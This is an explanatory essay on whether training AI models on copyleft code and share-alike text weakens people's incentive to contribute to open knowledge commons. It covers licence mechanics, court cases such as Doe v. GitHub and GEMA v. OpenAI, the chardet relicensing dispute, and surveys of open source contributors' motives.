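# Does training AI on copyleft code weaken the incentive to contribute to public knowledge commons?

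## Copyleft, the knowledge commons and the claim about incentives

Copyleft licenses let anyone use, change and share a work, on condition that any adapted version they share carries the same freedoms. Richard Stallman's GNU Project, which set out in 1983 to write a free operating system, developed the method for software. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, apply a similar condition to text. AI companies train models on all of this material and mostly do not share the models on the same terms. Critics say this breaks the bargain that made people contribute, and that contributions will fall as a result.

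### How copyleft works

"Free" in free software refers to liberty, not price. Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) in 1985 to support the GNU Project. The FSF lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose (freedom 0), to study and change it (freedom 1), to redistribute copies (freedom 2) and to distribute changed versions (freedom 3). Studying or changing a program requires its source code, the text programmers write before software turns it into instructions for a machine.

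Copyright law gives nobody these freedoms by default. A programmer owns the copyright in a program from the moment of writing it, and with some exceptions nobody else may copy, adapt or distribute it without permission. An author who wants everyone to have the four freedoms could give up the copyright by putting the program in the public domain. But as the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* points out, a middleman could then change the program a little and sell the result as a closed product, and the buyers would have none of those freedoms.

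Under copyleft, the author keeps the copyright but lets everyone use, modify and redistribute the program, or any program derived from it, on condition that the same license terms stay attached. Anyone who drops those terms loses permission and infringes the copyright. The condition applies only to distribution, so a firm that changes the program for its own use does not have to meet it.

Suppose a programmer publishes two hundred lines of code that convert dates between calendars. A company fixes an error in how the code handles leap years and builds it into a scheduling app that it sells. If the programmer chose the GNU General Public License (GPL), the main copyleft licence for software, the company must offer its customers the source code of the whole app, including the fix, and let them change it and pass it on. Permissive licences allow reuse in closed products, usually on condition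 that the copyright notice stays. Under the MIT licence, which is permissive, the company can keep the fix to itself as long as it includes the copyright notice and licence text with its copies.

Two variants of the GPL have different sharing requirements. Under the Lesser GPL (LGPL), the company could keep its app closed but would have to share its changes to the date code. The Affero GPL (AGPL) covers programs that run on servers. A company that lets customers use a modified GPL program over the web doesn't have to share the source, because it hasn't given them a copy, but under the AGPL it would have to offer them the source.

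For text, copyleft usually takes the form of a "share-alike" condition, a term used by Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes standard licences for works of all kinds. Wikipedia's articles and Stack Overflow's questions and answers both carry its Attribution-ShareAlike licence. A publisher may sell a book of Wikipedia articles, but must credit the writers and put any adaptation under the same licence, so that buyers may copy it too. The dispute over AI training therefore covers encyclopaedia articles and programming advice as well as code.

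### What copyleft protects

Code and text of this kind make up a knowledge commons, a stock that anyone may use and that volunteers or firms keep adding to. The astronomer Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, defines a commons more briefly as things "that no one owns and are shared by everyone". That definition fits folk tales better than Linux, whose many contributors own their parts and need that ownership to enforce the GPL. Williams also draws on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler to identify two groups a commons must guard against, defectors who take the shared wealth for private gain and incompetents who do more harm than good by taking part. Copyleft guards against defectors, while software projects rely on maintainers to guard against incompetents by reviewing each proposed change (a pull request) and deciding what to release.

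Copying a program does not use it up, which limits the harm that training can do. A company that trains on all of Wikipedia leaves Wikipedia as large as before. The commons can shrink only if people contribute less or maintain it less well. The incentive to contribute is therefore the main issue, and the GNU Project has long held that copyleft provides one. It gives the example of a programmer whose employer would rather sell her improvements than give them away. When the employer learns that it can legally distribute the improved version only as free software, it usually does so. According to the GNU Project, the GNU C++ compiler exists only because of this.

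This account comes from copyleft's inventors and has no comparison group. Clang, a rival C++ compiler, was developed under a permissive licence with heavy investment from Apple and Google. The example also describes legal pressure on firms, which differs from the reassurance volunteers may get from knowing that nobody can close off their work. AI training could weaken either one without affecting the other.

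### What training does with a text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. To train one, a company copies an enormous amount of text and code, much of it from the public web. Software splits this into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on training models only on openly licensed text, describes this stage, called pretraining, as critical to a model's development.

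The finished model can reproduce some passages of its training texts nearly word for word, although it does not keep a library of them. Researchers call this memorisation. According to a Creative Commons primer for AI developers, the only way to detect it for now is to find outputs that closely match an original.

The same primer shows why the terms on a text seldom apply to the model. A licence's conditions bind only people who need its permission. Many countries allow some copying without permission, and AI companies maintain that training falls within those exceptions, though courts have disagreed about this. Where the companies are right, the share-alike condition does not apply. Even where they are wrong, it takes effect only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access to the answers arguably shares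 neither, much like a firm that runs a modified GPL program for its web customers. Lawyers also disagree about whether weights are an adaptation of the training texts. A company willing to comply would still face a practical obstacle, because a typical training set mixes GPL code, share-alike text and ordinary copyrighted pages, and no single licence could satisfy all their owners.

Authors who dislike this can do little about it by choosing stricter licences. In *Keeping the Internet Human*, a presentation for Creative Commons, Hollich (2026) warns that such licences hamper human reusers while doing little to stop AI companies.

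### The claim, link by link

The argument that training weakens the incentive to contribute runs through six steps:

1. Companies train models on copyleft works without following the terms.
2. Contributors notice.
3. They expect less in return: fewer improvements shared back, less credit, less assurance that their work will stay free.
4. They contribute less.
5. The knowledge commons shrinks, or falls out of repair.
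6. Later models have poorer material to learn from, and people lose some of their capacity to check what AI systems produce, since that takes skill and independent references.

The first steps of the argument are fairly secure. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit that supports free software projects, says in its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* that every widely used AI coding system was trained on a good deal of well-known copyleft code. (FOSS is short for free and open source software.) People have also noticed that AI companies train on their work. *The Common Pile v0.1* cites a sharp rise from mid-2023 in websites that block the crawlers these companies use to collect training data. However, this rise doesn't show that volunteers have stopped contributing.

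A more basic objection to the step from noticing to expecting less is that many contributors never expected anything in return. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, rejects the idea of a social contract behind sharing. On this view, attaching an obligation to a gift turns it into an exchange and the commons into a marketplace, and the commons survives AI training as long as people keep it a commons. Williams, who thinks AI companies are defectors on an unmatched scale, nevertheless observes that people will do this kind of work for "the flimsiest of incentives". Contributors who need so little may not mind losing reciprocity, or they may easily lose so slight a motive. In its posts on *cc signals*, a project to let creators state how AI may use their work, Creative Commons treats the effect on people's motivation to share as a question it is still exploring.

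### Other causes of the same decline

The training effect is the change in contributions caused by people knowing that their work is used to train AI. If a company released its model under the GPL, with the training data and everything else needed to rebuild it, the grievance behind the training effect would largely disappear. But people would still ask the model instead of Stack Overflow, and might do so more often because the model would be free.

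This second effect, substitution, occurs when people use an AI instead of visiting the commons or asking questions there. It can happen even if they don't resent AI training or know how models learn. It should show up mainly as fewer questions, mostly in subjects that models handle well, and should be stronger where people have easy access to a good model than where a government or an employer blocks it. A training effect should instead follow news about training. Contributions would drop when a site agrees to supply its users' posts to an AI company, and would drop more among people who had chosen copyleft licences than among those who had chosen permissive ones. They would recover, at least in part, on a site that credibly kept crawlers out.

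The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 complicates any test of whether training weakens the incentive to contribute, because it gave the public a substitute for these commons and also drew attention to the data used to train models. A fall in contributions after that date is not by itself evidence for either cause.

Contributors may also lose their audience. When an AI answers from their work, fewer readers visit, so contributors receive less thanks, reputation and sometimes income. This effect is easy to confuse with the training effect because both lead authors to hold back. But the effect of a lost audience should follow the drop in visits and be strongest among those who had most to gain from being seen, such as developers who sell services through their documentation pages, while anonymous editors should hardly react. Systems that look up a page when answering help to separate the two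 effects because they can reduce its readership without having trained on it. If they link to the source, they could also send some readers back, which would reduce the audience effect but not the training effect.

The last rival cause is a flood of low-quality AI submissions. Williams describes it as an attack on the review process that now affects software projects, Wikipedia and scientific publishing, and calls its consequences for people's motivation dire, but does not measure them. If this were the cause, submissions would rise while the share accepted fell, and maintainers would leave before ordinary contributors. A project that shut out AI submissions should also recover, even if companies kept training on its code. The flood also makes simple counts unreliable, because the number of pull requests can rise while the commons declines.

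AI could also weaken the commons in other ways that don't depend on contributors feeling cheated. The developer who writes jmmv.dev (2026) reported, after two months of using coding agents (AI systems that write, run and change software with little human input), that the work no longer brought the pride that had led to publishing code. This effect comes from using AI, and would be the same if the agents had been trained only on willingly donated code. In *Artificial Code*, the legal scholar Asay argues that because American law requires a human author, much AI-written code has no copyright for a copyleft licence to rest on. Asay expects firms to protect such code through secrecy and patents instead, which would shrink the commons and leave future models short of human work to learn from. That risks model collapse, in which models lose quality as each generation trains mostly on the output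 of earlier ones.

Contributors who feel cheated do not necessarily stop contributing. Asahi Linux, a project that makes Linux run on Apple's computers, had long put most of its own code under the MIT licence. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), it moved to the GPL in November 2026 after finding that someone had used AI for "license laundering", meaning reproducing its code without its licence terms. A study that counted only contributions would miss this reaction.

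### Where the parties stand

The FSF wants AI companies to give their users freedom and does not ask for payment. In 2026 it learned that the training data of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, apparently included a biography of Stallman under the GNU Free Documentation License, a copyleft licence for texts. It then urged developers to share complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code with every user. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* overstated this response. The FSF said only what it would ask for if it joined a lawsuit and a court found its licence violated.

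The Software Freedom Conservancy set out a similar ideal in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024): "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout". Its later recommendations are more pragmatic. The Conservancy considers the effect of training on licences undecided and warns against concluding that AI has ruined copyleft. It advises developers to put AI-assisted work under copyleft licences and accepts proprietary AI tools as a strategic compromise when they greatly speed up free software development.

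Codeberg, a German code-hosting association run by its members, sees LLMs as a threat to free software as a whole. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) explained its position after the members voted to bar largely AI-written projects. Licence laundering is one complaint, but most of the argument is about weak submissions that take maintainers a long time to review, contributors who suspect one another of using AI, and people who generate a throwaway program for themselves instead of improving a shared one. By their account, collaboration becomes less rewarding, so people do less of it, which makes it less rewarding still. This would happen even without any breach of copyleft. SourceHut (2026), another code host, decided on similar limits a month later.

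An opposing view holds that training is a way of studying code. In a reader discussion at LWN, a Linux news site, the commenter rgmoore argued that any ban on AI training violates freedom 1. NYKevin (2026), in *Is it free software?*, agreed, adding that the freedom belongs to the person who trains the model, not to the model. These comments are pseudonymous, but they concern the central question in the legal and moral dispute, which is whether a model is the result of studying a program or a modified version of it. Copyleft places no conditions on the result of study, but anyone who distributes a modified version must do so on the program's terms. Even rgmoore accepts that a model's output infringes copyright when it repeats a large fragment of someone's work.

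Others think that AI will enlarge the commons by making it easier to contribute. In its 2024 statement, the Conservancy credited AI assistants with helping newcomers find their way around unfamiliar code. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, objected to Codeberg's new rule because he thinks a host should be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the open source software it carries. Williams grants that AI gives something back, including new mathematical results, but he thinks it misleading to compare AI companies to sellers of fertiliser, because scholarship is mostly not done for profit and the AI companies are out to amass fortunes. That objection bears on whether the arrangement is fair, but AI could still enlarge the commons however much the companies earn.

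## What courts and relicensing disputes show about copyleft's force

Courts would have to decide whether a model is the result of studying a program or a modified version of it, but the main American case on AI and open source code went through its appeal in 2026 without addressing that question. Such cases can settle whether a licence's terms bind an AI company, or a person who uses AI to rewrite a program. They can't show how contributors react, because a volunteer may quit over a practice that judges find lawful or accept one that they find unlawful.

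### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, the world's largest host of open source code, along with its owner Microsoft and OpenAI. GitHub and OpenAI had trained a model on billions of lines of public code to build Copilot, a paid assistant that writes blocks of code on request. The programmers had published code on GitHub under open source licences, which commonly require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost verbatim without any of these.

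The claim that reached the appeals court rested on section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The section forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", which includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. For copyleft, the licence terms matter more than the name, because someone who receives GPL code without them has no way of knowing that adapted versions must stay free. The section also seemed to offer a way around fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Violations carry damages of $2,500 to $25,000 each. In *Beyond Infringement*, a *Stanford Law Review* note written before the ruling, Bersh (2026) interpreted the section as requiring that a work's licence be copied along with the work.

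On 16 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected the claim. The panel accepted that the programmers could sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But on the programmers' own account, Copilot works by predicting the most likely continuation of a piece of code. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, concluded that Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices, so it does not "remove or alter" them as the section prohibits. By this logic, someone who writes out a poem from memory and leaves it unsigned has not removed the poet's signature, though they may still infringe the poet's copyright.

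The trade association CCIA had filed a brief on GitHub's side, and its *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomed the decision. But CCIA acknowledges that the ruling doesn't protect all AI-generated code, and that a close resemblance between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

The programmers also argued that the companies stripped the notices from the code before training on it. This argument would have avoided the court's objection, because the files the companies collected did carry notices. The panel refused to consider it, holding that the programmers had forfeited it. The court wrote that the complaint "is not about training. It just isn't" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*; the headline misnames the court). Other programmers could plead the argument properly in a new case.

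According to *The Copilot Litigation*, a law firm's page on the case, the programmers never sued for copyright infringement. The appeal therefore did not decide whether training on their code was fair use or whether Copilot's near copies infringe. Karen Sandler, executive director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Vaughan-Nichols that it was "very easy to overread this decision" and pointed out that the court had left open the possibility that generated code could infringe. Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, stressed that the court had not decided whether the companies honoured the developers' licences.

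The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was more pleased. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) had filed a joint brief in the case, and Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the outcome a big win for internet users and programmers. EFF thought the plaintiffs were trying to turn a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability. EFF does not oppose free software, and a rule that punished all similar code lacking a notice would also threaten programmers who write compatible versions of existing programs, which is how much free software began.

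O'Brien's question is still before the district court. In 2024 that court left two claims standing, one for violating open source licences and one for breach of contract (*Judge dismisses majority of GitHub Copilot copyright claims*, 2024). Miller describes both as contract claims. Contract claims have an advantage for copyleft because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. But the companies can argue that they never entered a contract, because fair use let them train on the code without accepting anyone's licence. They can also argue that federal copyright law displaces a contract claim that merely repeats a copyright complaint. If the programmers overcome both objections, their case could test more directly than the appeal did whether the licence terms bind AI companies.

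### The chardet rewrite

A second way to escape copyleft is to have a coding agent write a replacement for the program. The best-known case concerns chardet, a small and very widely used Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL. Pilgrim withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has made every release since 2012. Blanchard had long wanted a different licence because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. Corbet (2026) recounts in *The relicensing of chardet* that Blanchard still thought the change impossible in 2021.

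In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Anthropic's Claude, under the MIT licence. Pilgrim reappeared within days to object, arguing that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL. Pilgrim said that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, because its developers had seen plenty of the old code, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

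The argument depends on clean-room development. Copyright protects the way a program is written, not the job it does, so anyone may write a new program that does the same job. To prove that they didn't copy, companies separate two teams. One studies the original and writes a specification, and the other, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the specification. Compaq used this method in the 1980s to write its own version of the basic software in IBM's personal computer. A copyright owner generally has to show both that the defendant had access to the original and that the new work is substantially similar to it, and a clean room prevents the owner from showing access.

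Blanchard, who had worked on the project for more than a decade, did not deny having had access to the old code. Blanchard argued that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that new code does not derive from the old, and that comparing the two directly can show the same thing. JPlag, a tool that detects plagiarism in source code, found at most 1.29 per cent similarity between version 7.0.0 and the release before it, and 0.64 per cent with version 1.1. Other pairs of releases scored between 80 and 93 per cent. Blanchard also described the process: a design document, an empty folder with no access to the old code, an instruction to Claude not to base anything on GPL or LGPL code, and then human review and testing of every part.

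Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, found a gap in this account. The project's planning documents showed that Claude had looked at one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties. Claude had also very probably seen chardet during training, though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this. Willison still leaned towards thinking the rewrite was legitimate, but he called both sides' arguments credible.

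The similarity figures are good evidence against line-by-line copying, but they don't settle whether version 7.0.0 took over the old program's design in enough detail to count as copying. Corbet gives the example of asking a model to translate chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. A comparison tool would find almost no similarity, yet most people would agree that the translation derived from the original. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the GPL and LGPL's third versions, wrote that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material from the old versions that survived in the new one. He saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, but would not have chosen the MIT licence.

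Much of the anger was about the name. Blanchard published the rewrite as the next version of chardet, so it could reach existing users as an ordinary update. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argued that independent code needs its own identity, and that the value Blanchard kept was the trust attached to the old name. Corbet thought that the same code under a new name would have drawn far fewer objections. Copyright does not normally protect names, so this complaint could fail legally even if it is morally right.

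Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and uncertain. The project has since moved further from copyleft, and the chardet release notes now list version 7.0.0 under 0BSD, which drops even the MIT licence's requirement to keep the copyright notice. According to the notes, Claude also made later improvements, and the rewrite is 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0. The rewrite gave users who care only about function a better library, but developers who wanted improvements to stay under the LGPL lost that assurance.

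Agents can threaten copyleft by rebuilding a program from its tests and documentation, perhaps without having trained on its code. Ronacher, quoted by Willison, observes that people can now rebuild software from its test suite alone. A capable enough model could do this even if it were trained only on code whose authors had agreed, so banning companies from training on copyleft code would not prevent it. Free software developers can also use agents to rebuild closed programs.

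Asahi Linux's move from the MIT licence to the GPL shows the limits of using a stricter licence to stop copying. According to the Russian news report *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), makers of commercial clones had copied unfinished code from the developers' personal repositories, published adaptations without credit, and sometimes rewritten code with AI tools to hide its origin. The GPL will help against a company that openly builds a closed product on Asahi's code, which the MIT licence allows. It adds less against disguised copies, because publishing a copy without its notice already broke the MIT licence and the developers must still prove the copying. Neither licence applies to a rewrite that contains none of the original's copyright-protected material.

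### The theory that the GPL covers the model

Some free software advocates hold that a model trained on GPL code must itself be licensed under the GPL. They argue that training copies the program and that the finished weights retain part of it, which makes the model a modified version of the program. Under section 5 of GPLv3, anyone who distributes a modified version must license the whole of it under the GPL and supply the source. If courts accepted this argument, companies could not lawfully distribute a closed model trained on GPL code.

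The licence's wording makes each step difficult. It defines modifying a program as copying from it or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". If fair use covers training, the company needed no permission, so on this definition it has not modified anything. The company could also avoid the copyleft duty by hosting the model instead of distributing it. The Affero GPL covers hosted programs, but only modified versions, so whether training counts as modification would again be in question.

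If a court found GPL code inside a model's weights, it might still not extend the licence to all of them. The GPL does not extend to separate works that are merely stored alongside GPL code (an "aggregate" in the licence's terms). A company could argue that a memorised function is similarly separate from the billions of unrelated numbers around it. A copyleft advocate would reply that the numbers are not separate, because the weights that reproduce the function also help produce the model's other outputs. Courts have no settled test for this. A finding of infringement would also not automatically place the model under the GPL. The usual remedies are damages and an order to stop infringing, and a company could comply with the order by withdrawing the model, retraining it without the code or blocking the offending outputs.

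The theory's best support so far comes from a case about song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI after its models returned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in answer to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that fixing them in the weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights are only numbers that express probabilities. European law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception does not cover memorising a work. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

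OpenAI disputed the ruling, a first-instance judgment open to appeal. A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a nearly opposite view of model weights in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. It held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store its training images. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, and the Munich court had outputs that matched the originals.

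If the Munich court's reasoning survives, it would apply to memorised code as readily as to lyrics. The author of a memorised GPL function would have a claim against a company that distributes the model's weights, and perhaps against one that only hosts them, since the court found a copy in the model itself. But the court did not find that the whole model was an adaptation of the texts it had memorised, a finding the GPL theory requires. The ruling also would not help the many contributors whose code a model has learned from without memorising.

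### Licences written for AI training

Because existing licences fit models badly, *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which extends copyleft from the training data to the generative model trained on it. A company that trained on the calendar code described earlier and released the resulting model would have to release that model on copyleft terms as well. The licence would state this duty outright, so it would not depend on whether weights count as a modified version. Its proponents expect it to give developers more control over their work and to encourage open models. They concede that open models are easier to misuse and say that the licence would need regulation alongside it.

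Where training is fair use, though, a company needs no licence and can ignore the new clause and the old ones. The clause may have more force in the European Union, where copyright owners can reserve their rights against commercial text and data mining. After a valid reservation, a company needs the owner's permission to mine the work, and the owner can attach conditions. The reservation must be in a suitable form, which for online material normally means machine-readable, so a sentence in a licence file may not be enough.

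The Free Software Foundation objects to another remedy, licences that forbid particular uses. A clause that banned AI training would conflict with freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and on rgmoore's reading with freedom 1 as well. In *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them*, Stallman argues that restrictions on use would rarely stop the conduct they target. He adds that if every author included one, users of a system built from hundreds of programs would have to comply with many different ones. In January 2025 the foundation classed the licence of Meta's Llama 3.1 model as nonfree, partly because it forbids certain uses.

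Contextual copyleft is closer to the foundation's tradition than a ban is, because it lets anyone train on the code on condition that the resulting model is also free. It is hard to decide when that duty should begin. If it began only when a company distributed the model, the company could again avoid it by hosting the model instead. Starting the duty at training would burden private use, which the GPL deliberately leaves unrestricted. A duty to everyone who uses the model over a network, as in the Affero GPL, would fall between the two.

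The Free Software Foundation's response to the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how poorly existing remedies serve copyleft's purpose. A group of authors had sued Anthropic over books it used to train its models. In June 2025 the judge held that the training was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The settlement paid rights holders about $3,000 for each eligible book and did not require Anthropic to release a model. The biography of Richard Stallman was already free to copy, so the foundation had no lost sales to recover. It wanted freedom for users instead, which the settlement could not provide.

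## What contributors say and which licences they choose

The claim that AI training weakens the incentive to contribute assumes that many ordinary contributors expect something in return, as the Free Software Foundation does, and would contribute less without it. Researchers have asked open source developers about their motives since around 2000. Most of the answers predate AI coding tools, so they can't show how people reacted to AI training, but they give some idea of how many people had a motive that training could weaken.

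### What contributors say moves them

In *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), Lakhani and Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on SourceForge, then a leading host of open source code. In October 2001 and April 2002, they emailed members of projects with more than one developer, and about a third replied. Each respondent chose up to three statements that best explained why they contributed to a particular project.

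Of the contributors surveyed, 59 per cent said they needed the software, 45 per cent found the code intellectually stimulating to write, and 41 per cent wanted to improve their skills. The motives closest to copyleft came next. A third believed that source code should be open, and 29 per cent felt obliged to contribute because they used free software themselves. Only 11 per cent wanted a better reputation among free software developers.

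Lakhani and Wolf then examined which motives went with longer hours. The strongest predictor was how creative a person felt while working on the project. Getting paid and liking the team had about half as much influence, and caring about reputation had about a third as much. Neither the sense of obligation nor the belief in open code was a significant predictor. Their model accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in hours.

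The averages also hide a minority made up largely of people with a sense of duty. They were the smallest group, 19 per cent of the sample, when Lakhani and Wolf grouped people with similar motives. In this group, 83 per cent felt obliged to contribute and 64 per cent believed code should be open. If AI training drives anyone away by breaking copyleft's bargain, it will probably be people like these. How much a project would lose depends on whether they are occasional contributors or the maintainers who keep it going.

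For *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues put many of the same questions to 242 contributors in the summer of 2020, whom they found mostly through social media and their own contacts. Respondents rated their agreement with 21 reasons for contributing. Improving one's skills came first, with 93 per cent agreeing, and intellectual stimulation second. Reputation came tenth, career prospects eleventh, the felt obligation to give back fourteenth and payment last.

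One survey let people pick only three statements, while the other let them agree with all 21. Because this affects how people answer, Gerosa and colleagues compared only the order of the ten statements that both surveys included. Reputation rose from last place to fifth, obligation fell from sixth to eighth, and needing the software for work fell from third to seventh.

Gerosa and colleagues also asked contributors to explain in their own words why they started and why they continued. About 13 per cent gave reciprocity as a reason for starting and 18 per cent as a reason for continuing, so the desire to give back seems to grow as people become more involved. The odds of naming free software ideology as a reason to continue were 4.6 times as high among contributors with at least 15 years' experience as among those with three years or less. These veterans are also more likely to be maintainers,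 so the few who care most about the principle may do more than their share of the work.

Both surveys reached only people who were contributing at the time, so they missed the people the claim about incentives concerns, volunteers who quit because companies took code and gave nothing back. Lakhani and Wolf left out projects with a single developer. Men made up 97.5 per cent of their sample and about 83 per cent of the later one, and most respondents in both lived in North America or Europe. Neither survey covered Wikipedia's editors or people who answer questions on Stack Overflow.

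Von Krogh, Haefliger and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots and Rainbows*, reviewed 40 studies and sorted contributors' motives into ten types: ideology, altruism, kinship with other developers, fun, reputation, reciprocity, learning, own use, career and pay. One of the studies, by Sonali Shah (2006), examined a situation close to the one AI training creates. She compared an open developer community with a "gated" one, in which a company controlled access to the development process. Volunteers in the gated community knew the company held the rights to the code and suspected it of putting its own interests first. They contributed only when they needed the result themselves, while people who worked for enjoyment tended to end up in the open community.

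When Shah's volunteers thought the terms unfair, they narrowed their contributions to work that served their own needs. If developers responded to AI training in the same way, they would keep fixing the bugs that bothered them but do less of the work that mainly benefits others, such as answering questions or reviewing strangers' changes. The parallel is imperfect because Shah's study was qualitative and the company in it ran the project, whereas an AI company has no control over the projects whose code it trains on.

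### Which motives AI training could weaken

"Reciprocity" has several meanings in this research, and AI training threatens only one of them. Developers who have used free software may feel indebted to the people who wrote it and contribute code in return. They may also fix someone's program in the hope that the person will return the favour. Training undermines neither motive. It threatens the reciprocity that copyleft adds, a promise that strangers will share the adaptations they distribute, which critics say AI companies have broken.

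Both surveys let respondents say that they felt obliged to contribute because they used free software. That statement ranked low, but it concerns what respondents feel they owe, so its rank is little evidence of how much they value copyleft's promise. The belief that source code should be open is more relevant, and 80 per cent of the people whom Gerosa and colleagues surveyed gave it as a reason for contributing. This is also weak evidence, because agreeing required nothing of them and a person can want code to be open without minding what companies do with it.

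*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026), the newest synthesis, has a similar problem because it puts reciprocity and needing the software in a single category. It combined correlations from 29 samples totalling 9,632 contributors, most of them from open source projects and the rest from settings such as citizen science and online contests. A correlation of 1 would mean that a motive and the work people did rose in exact step, and 0 that they were unrelated. Seven of the eight factors had a reliable positive link with effort, from 0.11 for career and skills to 0.28 for identifying with the community. The exception was the category that included reciprocity, which had a correlation of 0.16 with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.41. Omidmand and Nosratabadi recommend that researchers measure the private need and the duty to give back separately,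 which is necessary to find out how much work depends on reciprocity alone.

The table compares the main motives across these studies. Its last column is a judgement about training only. If people use AI instead of the commons, that could weaken some of these motives in other ways.

| Motive | Share choosing it in 2001–02 (Lakhani and Wolf) | Rank among 21 reasons in 2020 (Gerosa and colleagues) | Correlation with effort (Omidmand and Nosratabadi) | Could training weaken it? |
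|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needing the software | 58.7% | 12th for work, 15th for other uses | 0.16, combined with reciprocity | Hardly |
| Enjoyment | 44.9% | 2nd | 0.24 | Hardly |
| Skills and career | 41.3% for skills, 17.5% for status | 1st for skills, 11th for career | 0.11 | Hardly, unless authors lose credit |
| Belief in open code | 33.1% | joint 6th | not measured | Yes |
| Duty to give back | 28.6% | 14th | 0.16, combined with own need | Only if the duty depends on others sharing too |
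| Reputation | 11.0% | 10th | 0.26 | Yes, if AI output omits authors' names |
| Pay | not on the list | joint last | 0.25 | Only through the employer |

The rows for career and reputation draw heavily on the work of the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, who asked in 2002 why skilled programmers would work unpaid on something that anyone could use. Their answer, as Lakhani and Wolf summarise it, was that programmers contribute as long as the benefits exceed the costs. Some benefits are immediate, such as a wage or a working program. Later benefits include job offers, because employers can judge a programmer's ability from contributions that are public, carry the author's name and are reviewed by other developers. The reviews also improve the programmer's skills.

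On this account, training on code does not harm its author as long as the project's page still shows who wrote what. The harm comes if users and employers see the work only in AI answers that leave out the author's name. The programmers who sued GitHub made this complaint, saying that Copilot reproduced their code without their names. Part of the damage would come from losing an audience, not from training itself.

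Omidmand and Nosratabadi found some support for the idea that reputation motivates people only when others can see it. The desire for reputation had a correlation of 0.35 with effort on platforms that display points, ranks or badges, and zero on platforms that don't, although the zero rests on only three samples. GitHub and Stack Overflow both display such markers. Training AI on their content does not remove the markers, but they are worth less to a contributor if fewer people visit.

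For developers who contribute as part of their jobs, the employer's motives matter more than their own. Lakhani and Wolf put about 40 per cent of their sample in this category, including people whose supervisors knew they worked on the project in office hours. These developers spent about 50 per cent more time on open source than volunteers did. An employer may pay for improvements to a copyleft program partly because it expects competitors to share theirs. AI training would weaken that reason if competitors could use models to reproduce the program without being bound by its licence, as the chardet dispute suggests they might. Surveys of individual developers do not measure this effect on employers.

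### What licence choices reveal

Some economists have tried to infer contributors' motives from their choice of licence, because that choice has consequences that answering a survey does not. Belenzon and Schankerman (2015), in *Motivation and Sorting of Human Capital in Open Innovation*, studied a large set of code contributions, recording for each one the licence of the project that received it and the licences of the projects its author belonged to. They classed people who belonged only to projects with licences like the GPL as driven by the work itself or by principle, and people who belonged only to projects with licences that allow closed reuse as seeking outside rewards.

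Belenzon and Schankerman found that developers sorted themselves strongly by licence. Project leaders who kept more freedom to exploit the code commercially received fewer contributions from the most productive developers among those who favoured copyleft. They also concluded that reputation and job prospects mattered more than reciprocity, by which they meant helping a project in the expectation that its members would help in return. That conclusion doesn't show how much developers value copyleft's promise that derived code will stay open, but the sorting suggests that some productive developers value it a good deal. The main weakness is that they inferred developers' motives from the licences. Someone may join a GPL project because it makes a program they use every day.

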